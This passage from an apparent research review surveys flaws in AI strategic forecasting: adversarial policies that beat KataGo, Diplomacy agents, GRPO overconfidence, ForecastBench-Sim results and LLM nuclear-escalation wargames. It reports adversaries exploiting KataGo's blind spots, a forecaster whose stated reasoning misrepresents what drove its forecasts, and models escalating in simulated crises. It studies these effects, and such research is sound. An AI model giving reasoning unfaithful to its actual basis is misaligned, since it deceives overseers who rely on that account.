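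(The first figure in the last column is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training. The last figure is high because the transformer had little training. Adapting the existing adversary to it took less computation than training the transformer itself.)

All three defences failed against new attacks, and most of the reliable attacks were variations on the same encirclement. These variations look much alike to a person and are equally easy to stop. Another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, using 6% as much computation as its target.

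The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A better attack might exist, so the win rates are only lower limits on each version's weakness. This makes it hard to compare defences. The May 2024 version, for example, had more training on bad positions than the December 2023 version but lost more often, to a different adversary.

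Repeated adversarial training also weakened KataGo. With equal search, the original beat the nine-round version in 66% of games. The attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from.

Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well. If border analysts discovered that their adviser misjudged night crossings, they could probably fix that error by adding night crossings to its simulated crises. The Go results suggest that a rival might still find a slight variation that fools the adviser, and that a test using only the original night crossing would not reveal this weakness.

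Since two very different networks have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An agent that meets only opponents with its own strengths and reasoning may settle on a way of judging groups that usually works and never find out where it fails. They don't rule out other causes, such as a general limitation of deep learning. Training against a varied population of agents is one of the remedies they propose but did not test. Nobody appears to have published a stronger test of defences since, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) still lists KataGo's weakness to such attacks among the known flaws of self-play programs.

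### Errors without an adversary

An adversary's win rate measures how badly a program can fail when someone is searching for its mistakes, not how often its forecasts are wrong in ordinary use. KataGo could be well calibrated over millions of normal games and still lose almost every game to the adversary.

An adviser can also have an unexploitable policy but a poor forecast. In the game of the two passes, an adviser trained by ideal self-play would expect an attack in the north 25% of the time. Suppose the real rival goes north 60% of the time, perhaps because its generals know the terrain. The adviser's policy still loses no more than 0.75 units on average, but its forecast is badly miscalibrated, which makes it inadequate for a minister who wants a forecast. An adviser that knew the true rate would guard the north every time and lose only 0.4 units on average, although the rival could then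 exploit it by switching to the south.

Shih and colleagues report errors that nobody had tried to provoke. They studied a program that solves life-and-death problems, in which one player tries to save a group and the other tries to capture it. Its network had learned from 2.5 million self-play games. On 106 problems from a well-known book, the better of two versions solved 83 within five minutes, but the network misjudged rare patterns. In one problem, it assigned a probability of 0.13 to the move that eventually solved the position and 0.24 to a less efficient move. One version of the program then used about 300,000 simulations on the less efficient move. In another problem, the network's estimates were inaccurate for the first two moves of the solution and correct only after the third.

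Users have reported similar errors in KataGo itself. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post about training KataGo on a notoriously hard Go problem, lists unusual shapes and large fights as weaknesses of modern Go programs. To address these, the developers started self-play from positions in earlier human attempts at the problem, without giving KataGo people's judgments about the best moves. This gave it training on positions it would otherwise rarely reach. Even so, *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2021), a website about one such problem, describes a line of play on which KataGo seemed to have had little training. About half of a series of self-play games from that line contained mistakes, and more search did not reliably reduce them.

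Later training can also undo earlier learning. The forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness* describes a newer network that misread a ladder, a chase across the board that beginners learn to recognise, even after more than 500,000 simulated continuations. An older network read the same ladder correctly. These are single cases that users happened to notice, so they can't show how often such errors occur.

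### Many equilibria in Diplomacy

Even perfect self-play can fail in games with several players. Every equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the same result, so an agent can learn any of them, but in other games a policy may work only if the other players follow the same equilibrium.

Copies of an AI adviser always share the same conventions, so self-play never tests what happens when two sides follow different ones. For example, two governments might both announce their military exercises and treat any unannounced exercise as a threat, or both keep exercises secret and treat them as routine. Either convention works if both sides follow it. But an adviser trained on the first could mistake a routine exercise for the start of an invasion, while one trained on the second could miss a real warning. More computation does not help, because the rules of the game don't determine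 which convention people use.

Researchers have studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A player can order units to support another player's, and winning almost always requires cooperation. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they communicate only through their moves.

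DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games, reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, it did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that DORA's preferred orders matched those of human players 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for a related agent that began with a model of human play.

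Starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent human-like. Jacob and colleagues describe an earlier agent that first imitated people and then trained by self-play, after which its cooperation broke down. It became stronger against other self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitated people. Bakhtin and colleagues found that unconstrained agents moved further from human play as they trained.

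### A penalty for departing from human play

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, keeps a model of human play in the objective throughout. They first train a policy τ to imitate human players. The agent then looks for a policy π that maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π) − λ KL(π‖τ),

where *u*(π) is the agent's expected score given the other players' policies. The KL divergence, used earlier to compare forecasts, measures how far the agent's policy is from the human one. It is the sum of π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) over all actions *a*, here with natural logarithms. The weight λ sets the cost of departing from human play.

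After many rounds of search, the probability of each action is approximately proportional to

τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the average score the action would have earned against the other players' choices. Suppose people attack in 10% of similar positions and hold back in the rest, and that attacking raises the expected score by 0.1. With λ = 1, the policy attacks 11% of the time, almost exactly as people do. With λ = 0.1, it attacks 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, more than 99.9%.

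In tests on human games of Diplomacy, the agent was penalised for departing from human play, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. At a λ of 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and predicted people's orders about 6% better.

Adding some planning can also help a model predict what people do. In chess, pure imitation predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900, and adding a suitable amount of search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated around 1100, the best setting added only 0.2 percentage points, and giving the imitation model too little weight reduced accuracy from 51.1% to 47.4%. Jacob and colleagues think stronger players plan further ahead. A decision-support model that treats all rivals as equally good planners would mispredict some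 of them.

The method handles very rare actions poorly. If people choose an action once in a million similar positions and λ is 0.1, the policy would choose it only about 2% of the time, even if it raised the score by a full point, the difference between nothing and outright victory. In practice, the search would probably never consider the action, because it examines at most 30 likely actions per player each turn. Ignoring such actions is sensible in a board game, but a model advising ministers about a border could miss the unprecedented surprise attack they most need to hear about.

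### Diplodocus against human players

Bakhtin and colleagues combined the penalty with self-play to train Diplodocus. The agent draws a separate λ for each simulated player, so some closely imitate people while others mostly pursue their own score. When Diplodocus chooses its own moves, it usually uses a low λ of 0.0001, so it simulates other players as more like typical humans than it is. The model of human play stays fixed during training, so self-play can't make it drift.

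The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each with six people who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The ranks in the table are among the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Other players in its training | Average score | Rank |
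|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Partly human-like, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Partly human-like, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Fixed imitations of people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%. DORA scored slightly less than that, and Diplodocus-High beat it by 14 percentage points, which is nearly three standard errors. Using human data in some form clearly helped. The tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus uses the data better than BRBot, because the 4-point gap between them is less than one standard error. In separate games among artificial agents, though, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best humans, and that a contractor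 ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

A border adviser would have much less human data. The chess models that Jacob and colleagues used each learned from about 10 million games, while the border archive has 200 crises. A policy fitted to so few cases would give little information about how a particular government behaves under pressure. A fixed model of past behaviour would also become outdated if a new leader took over or if rivals learned how the adviser worked.

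### Repetition that looks like variety

Language models can also generate their own training problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a language model, the Challenger, writes questions and another, the Solver, answers them. The Solver answers each question several times. If *s* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

min(*s*, 1 − *s*) − λ*P*,

so it earns most for questions on which half the answers agree. Here λ sets the weight of *P*, a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on the new questions, with its own most common answers as the labels, and the process repeats.

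*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found that this process improved a 4-billion-parameter model for three rounds and then made it worse. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth round. Over the rounds, the share of new questions that another language model judged to be repeats of the most similar earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%, even though the falling repetition penalty suggested growing variety.

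The penalty failed to detect the repetition for two reasons. It compared questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger could return to old ones. It also compared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counted as different from one about cars and wheels even if both required the same calculation. Li and colleagues' remedy keeps a memory of earlier questions, translates each question into a short program that solves it, and penalises similar programs. It also mixes earlier questions into the Solver's training. With these changes, the average score was 52.6 after five rounds, and the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The final score was 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the program comparison.

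A collection of simulated crises could have the same problem. The names, terrain and weapons might vary, but the rival always backs down at the same point. Li and colleagues warn that their remedy may not work in fields that are hard to express as code, and crisis diplomacy is probably one of them.

The rewards would also discourage the Challenger from asking about rare events and the Solver from predicting them. Suppose the Challenger describes a crisis with a 1% chance of catastrophe and asks how it will end, and the Solver answers "catastrophe" 1% of the time. Then *s* is 0.99, and the Challenger's reward before the penalty is 0.01 out of a possible 0.5, so it learns to avoid describing such crises. The Solver's most common answer is "peace", and training on that label pushes the probability of catastrophe towards zero. More varied questions would not fix this, because the reward would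 still count a rare outcome as a wrong answer.

### Training against varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* how much the choice of opponents can affect what an agent learns about others. Their agents are small recurrent networks that play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

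In the main experiment, an agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players that followed fixed, randomly chosen rules. The researchers didn't tell the agent which kind it was facing. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. They ended up defecting when they trained only against each other, or when the researchers told them at the start of each game who the opponent was.

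Weis and colleagues explain the difference as a sequence of stages. An agent that faces varied, unidentified opponents learns to work out what the other player is doing and adapt during the game. This makes it open to extortion, because an opponent can steer it towards cooperating while taking more than a fair share. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The researchers tested each stage separately and found the expected behaviour, although with one of their two training methods, pairs of extorting agents sometimes went back to defecting.

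One of the training methods resembles the border loop. A single network predicts both players' moves and the rewards, and the agent uses it as a simulator to compare its options. After each batch of games, the researchers train a new network on all the games so far. Unlike the border adviser's rollouts, these games follow the true rules, so training on their results corrects the network's mistakes.

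The same game and learning methods therefore produced opposite strategic priors, depending on the opponents and the information the agents had about them. Neither prior came from evidence about people. The simple players followed random rules and reacted only to the previous round, so an adviser trained against them could still be wrong about a government that remembers a betrayal from years before. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to large language models, which already adapt to their input, but they did not test any.

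## Tests of language models that forecast uncertain events

In self-play, an agent earns its reward by winning, so its forecasts only have to be good enough to win. Developers can instead reward a language model for the forecasts themselves. For example, they ask it whether a border crisis will end in catastrophe, and the model writes some reasoning and then a probability. Once the crisis is over, a scoring rule computes a reward from the probability and the outcome. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that earned high rewards.

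Under a proper scoring rule, the true probability gets the best score only on average, so a single outcome can mislead. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The right forecast is one in six, but a more extreme forecast would have scored better whichever way the die landed.

Levy tested how much this randomness matters using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model learned from the answers themselves, and another learned only from random yes-or-no outcomes whose probabilities were set by the answers. The second model ended up closer to the first in one of two runs, and closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting in the other. With a small training set, then, how much a forecaster learns can depend on luck.

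### How GRPO pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for training language models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of answers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

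Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation does harm, unlike subtracting the mean, because all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome.

Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 1%, and the border adviser forecasts 1% in half of its answers and 0.5% in the other half. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The reward for the 0.5% answers is 0.005 higher than for the 1% answers after a peaceful ending, and 0.693 lower after a catastrophe. Over 100 crises, the 0.5% forecast gains about 0.50 from the 99 peaceful endings and loses 0.69 in the one catastrophe. Without the division, training therefore favours the correct forecast of 1%.

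Because the standard deviation in this group is half the gap, dividing by it always gives the better answers an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1, whether the gap is 0.005 or 0.693. The lower forecast scores better 99 times in 100, so training favours it. By the same reasoning, training would then favour 0.25% over 0.5%. For an event with a probability above one half, the higher forecast scores better more often, and training pushes the estimate towards 100%.

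### Overconfidence in practice

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards, with three alternatives that don't. One is GRPO without the division. The other two are PPO, which compares each reward with a prediction from a second learned model, and RLOO, which compares it with the average reward of the other answers.

The first test used 10,000 invented yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes". A minimal model chose among forecasts from 1% to 99%. GRPO trained it to forecast 1% in every category with a true rate below one half and 99% in every category with a true rate above one half. In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell, and its rewards were based on real laboratory results.

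| Algorithm | Calibration error, invented questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so GRPO's forecasts about genes were off by 29 percentage points on average. Accuracy measures only whether a forecast is on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

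Neither test covers rare events. The answer to half of the gene questions was "yes", and forecasts could not go below 1%. In the first test, a category with a true rate of 1% would have received the right forecast by accident, along with every category at 20% or 40%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the result to real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a dated news archive and forecast 1,028 events at several dates before each one resolved. Their system, AlphaBet, uses GRPO without the division. On 230 later events, the outcome it rated most likely occurred 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training, and its Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. It still forecast less accurately than the crowd on the same events, and the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred was typically about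 two-thirds of the crowd's.

When the researchers put the division back, forecasts got steadily worse as training went on, whether the reward was the Brier or the logarithmic score. Accuracy again barely changed. They also derive what the division makes the model aim at. For large groups of answers, the target probability of outcome *k* is proportional to

*q*(*k*) / (σₖ + ε),

where *q*(*k*) is the true probability and σₖ is the spread of rewards when *k* happens.

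If a model's answers about a yes-or-no event cluster tightly around one forecast, and we ignore ε, the target odds under either scoring rule are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently states. Training therefore pushes a model that correctly forecasts 1% towards odds of (1/99)², a probability of about 0.01%, and the target falls further as the model's forecasts fall. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, although Ye and colleagues saw only excessive sharpening in their runs.

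Forecasting models trained by reinforcement learning can also be overconfident for reasons nobody has isolated. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that one such model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was overconfident across a range of sampling temperatures. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations gave much better calibrated estimates of whether its answer was correct than its stated confidence did, so the trained model contained usable information about uncertainty that its forecasts didn't reflect. Its written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to what influenced its forecasts. In 23% of the cases where removing a news article changed the forecast a lot, the reasoning stayed the same.

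### Forecasting events with known probabilities

ForecastBench-Sim replays simulated worlds, which makes it possible to check whether a forecast of 1% should have been 2%. The studies of real events don't allow that check. Lee and colleagues gave 24 language models a written report on the state of a paused simulation and asked about its future. They compared each forecast with the share of 1,000 continuations from the same point in which the event occurred.

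The researchers used three simulators. In the city game, 15 cities ran without a mayor for three to ten game years, and the questions included whether a nuclear meltdown or a second earthquake would occur. In FreeCiv, a strategy game, five computer-controlled civilizations explored, traded and fought. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and continued them to turn 210. The third simulator, Starsim, modeled a disease spreading among 5,000 people, with or without a vaccination campaign.

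In this benchmark, a rare event is one that occurred in at least one continuation but at most 5% of them. Lee and colleagues selected these events by their probability before drawing any particular outcome, so the scores don't favour forecasters who exaggerate.

| | City game | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions per model | 940 | 300 |
| Mean true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Mean forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
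| Models that beat a constant forecast of 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Every model overstated the danger on average, though in the city game the more capable models overstated it less. A precaution that costs 50 units and prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth buying only if the probability of the loss is above 5%. A forecast of 15% for an event with a true probability of 1.5% would therefore lead a government to buy the precaution needlessly.

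The comparison with a constant 5% is harsh, though, because that forecast uses the fact that every question in the set is about a rare event, which the models didn't know. The base rate, which is the average probability of the same question in other cities or games, doesn't use it either, and in the strategy game it averaged 17% for events with a true probability of 2%. For example, if war between two civilizations usually has a probability of 17% and the benchmark keeps only the games where it is 2%, a forecaster who knew only the usual rate would say 17%. Some of the measured overstatement therefore comes from how the questions were selected, and some from the models seeing a summary while the continuations started from the full saved game.

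Selection does not explain everything, because the forecasts in the strategy game hardly followed the true probabilities. For events with probabilities from 5% to 95%, the correlation between forecast and truth was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The average forecast rose only from 26% for the least likely of these events (true probability about 9%) to 38% for the most likely (about 91%). Forecasts in such a narrow range will overstate the probability of rare events and understate that of likely ones.

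The epidemic test suggests that models could do better with the information they had. A standard set of epidemic equations, using only numbers printed in the report, forecast outbreaks without vaccination better than 17 of the 24 models did. The models did take vaccination into account, since all 23 that answered every vaccination question beat a baseline that ignored vaccination.

### Prompts, news and reasoning effort

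Eight models overstated rare events in the city game by an average of 15 percentage points when they answered one question per prompt, and by 7 points when they answered 50. Some of the difference came from copying a number in the formatting example. GPT-5 Mini gave that number, 65%, on a quarter of the single-question prompts. But a difference remained after the researchers excluded every answer of 65%.

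In the strategy game, forecasts were lower when questions were grouped, for likely events as well as rare ones, so scores improved on the rare events and worsened on the rest. This looks more like a general lowering of forecasts than better judgement of danger. A minister would probably ask about one catastrophe at a time, and forecasts overstated the risk most in that format.

The models also reacted strongly to news. Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the next 30 turns of a strategy game, such as a civilization's loss of three cities, and asked the same question again. The forecasts moved by an average of 17 points, while the true probabilities moved by 7. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but on average the forecasts became no more accurate. A decision-support model that reacted the same way might change its estimate of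 the probability of war far too much after a single report of troop movements.

The researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, which probably reduced the models' accuracy somewhat. Raising the setting by one level for seven models on 200 strategy-game questions improved five of them, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In an earlier version of the epidemic test, the mean error was 0.47 with default reasoning and 0.65 with the lowest setting. More reasoning might also reduce the overstatement, but neither check included rare events, so nobody has measured by how much.

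### Upper estimates that are too low

ForecastBench-Sim also includes range forecasts, such as for the number of cities a civilization will capture. A model's 75th percentile is the number that the result should exceed only a quarter of the time. In the strategy game, results exceeded it 55.8% of the time at 150 turns ahead, and between 55% and 70% of the time at every shorter horizon.

Few cities had changed hands by turn 60, and most quantities in the game grew quickly after that. A simple forecast that added the growth seen in other games to the current value beat every model by a wide margin. The models seem to have relied too much on how quiet the early game was.

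Lee and colleagues looked for the same error in forecasts of weekly measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962. On average across 28 models, the actual number of cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the model's 75th-percentile forecast 82.3% of the time. The error persisted when the researchers told the models that the numbers were measles cases.

This check is weaker than it appears because the researchers picked seasons with large outbreaks and used hindsight to start each forecast before the peak. A well-calibrated forecaster who didn't know about this selection would also have underestimated the outbreaks. The strategy-game result does not have this problem, because the researchers drew those questions at random from nearly all the candidates. The measles data support the direction of the error but provide little evidence of its size.

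Models exaggerate rare dangers, yet results often exceed their upper estimates. These findings are consistent because the results that exceeded the estimates were not rare. A model that names a 75th percentile is giving a 25% chance that the result will be higher, and in the strategy game a higher result was more likely than not. The models therefore understated the chance of a likely event, as they did in the yes-or-no questions. This doesn't show that they would understate a 1-in-100 extreme, since the benchmark did not test 99th-percentile estimates.

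In a crisis, an adviser that makes both errors can understate the expected deaths from a war even though it overstates the chance of one. Suppose it puts the chance of war at 3% when the true chance is 1%, and expects a war to kill 5,000 people when the true average is 50,000. Its forecast implies 150 expected deaths, but the true figure is 500.

### Where the reward comes from

Training on replayed outcomes, which Lee and colleagues propose but did not test, would largely remove GRPO's push towards 0 and 1. If the replays show that an event has probability *q*, developers can score each answer by its expected reward at *q* instead of waiting for one random outcome. The scoring rule measures closeness to *q*, so the closest answer in each group scores best, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the order. The push could return where several worlds with different probabilities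 produce the same report, because the division might weight those worlds unequally.

Levy tried something similar with 512 heavily traded questions on the betting site Polymarket, using their prices as the correct probabilities. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy reports that training on prices worked better than training on outcomes, but the two experiments also used different questions and sources of information. A forecaster trained on prices will also learn any errors the market makes about rare events.

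Developers would have to choose the training questions carefully, because a model trained only on the benchmark's rare events could earn a good reward by answering 1% or 2% to everything. In the strategy game, models that ranked high on rare events tended to rank low on ordinary ones (correlation −0.70), because generally giving low probabilities improved their forecasts of rare events but worsened the rest. Choosing questions without looking at their true probabilities would remove this shortcut.

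Another risk is that the model learns facts about the simulator instead of learning to forecast. Knowing how often the city game produces tornadoes, for example, does not help a model forecast border crises. Lee and colleagues gave the models a quiz of 206 statements about how the game works. Models that did well on the quiz also made better forecasts of ordinary events in the game, even after allowing for their general ability, but this link almost vanished for rare events.

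What a forecaster learns depends on the source of the outcomes it is trained on. Rewards from real events are right on average, but they arrive slowly and include few catastrophes. If all 1,028 of AlphaBet's training events had been crises with a 1% risk of catastrophe, about ten would have ended in one.

An independent simulator can generate any number of catastrophes, but if its catastrophe rate is wrong, more runs will not correct it. The error does at least stay constant, because training the forecaster does not change the simulator, and analysts can check the simulator against the historical record.

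When the outcomes come from the adviser's own rollouts, the reward is highest for a forecast that matches the rate of catastrophe in those rollouts, even if that rate is wrong. The adviser could therefore become perfectly calibrated against its rollouts without learning anything about the world. If the same model then serves as the next simulator, errors from the forecast training could carry over into the next set of outcomes. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, a correct forecast of 1% would drift towards zero, and later rollouts might contain almost no catastrophes to correct it. A model that initially gives a 1.5% event a probability of 15% might instead generate that event too often and earn rewards for predicting it. Both scenarios depend on the model's stated probabilities matching the rates at which it generates events, which none of these studies tested.

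## Language models in simulated crises and strategic games

When the border adviser simulates crises, how often they end in catastrophe depends on how the model plays each government. Researchers have studied this behaviour by having language models lead countries in invented crises, answer questions about nuclear policy and play simple games of cooperation.

### Nuclear crises between language models

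In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

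In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options whose numerical values they could not see.

| Type of action | Options | Hidden value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw 50 km behind the border |
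| Return to pre-crisis positions | 1 | 0 | – |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Launch a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear signals, threats and limited use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Strike one military target with a tactical weapon |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

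The side with the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game. Twelve games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

Any action valued at 125 or more had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of escalating by accident, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action one to three steps up the ladder, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

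In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 16, at least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The count of 20 may be slightly too high because it seems to include every action valued at 450 or more, two of which are only threats.

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario where both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose actions valued at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the value for strategic nuclear war.

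The models made about 650 choices in all and never picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took, returning to pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of which described a threat to the state's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

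The change also led opponents to make wrong predictions. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. A border adviser trained only on crises in which the rival backed down could make the same mistake.

### Other rules, other results

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, wargame designers League and Dawson (2026) got a much calmer result from a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. They let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the designers gave Red the explicit objective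 of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, by allowing free-form moves and by assigning no goals. The designers say they do not know which difference mattered.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that uses single decisions instead of whole games. It includes 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each of the eight models tested answered every version of every scenario five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

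The eight models chose one of the two nuclear options, threat or use, in 8% to 23% of these responses, and it was nearly always the threat. Each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The eight included GPT-5.2, which crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all its deadline games against Payne's other models.

The two studies count different things, which explains part of the contrast. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, 47% of games would include it at least once. Repetition could therefore make a rare choice a common outcome, but it would not by itself raise the share of games to 95%.

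The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A model's strategic prior is therefore better described as a distribution of choices than as a fixed attitude. One rollout per crisis would show little of that distribution, and keeping only the most common answer would discard the rare choices.

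### Two explanations of escalation

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the escalation to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on convincing others that they would use them. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and few of those discussions become training data.

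The benchmark partly supports this explanation. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios, so any difference in the answers must come from what the models associate with each country. The average rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Some of these differences may reflect real doctrine, so they aren't necessarily errors.

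The other explanation is the design of the games. Payne's rules reward escalation, because the higher action gains territory and the winning conditions don't count deaths. They also limit the effect of threatening cities until one side has used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wants to make that threat has a reason to use one. In one scenario, both sides receive instructions saying that success requires decisive nuclear action. A person playing to win might escalate too. Payne had no human players, so the experiment can't show how much of the escalation is specific to language models.

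Neither the training text nor the rules of the game can explain the models' behavior alone. GPT-5.2 fought very differently with and without a deadline, and Red became dangerous once it had an objective, so training text can't be the whole explanation. But different models also behaved differently in the same scenario. In Payne's test of alliance credibility, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats in a 16-turn game. The most likely explanation is that training gives a model a range of ways to reason about a crisis, and the game makes some of them more likely.

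Small changes to a wargame's set-up can have large effects on how much a model escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) partly repeated an earlier wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days. It used a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48%. Telling the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated the few nuclear actions.

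Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can make a model less aggressive, but not that its simulations become more accurate. A very low temperature could remove almost every catastrophe from a border simulator's rollouts.

### Language models compared with people

Researchers can at least compare models with people who play the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, choosing from 21 possible actions over two moves. The second move came after an American AI weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each simulated whole teams in the same crisis.

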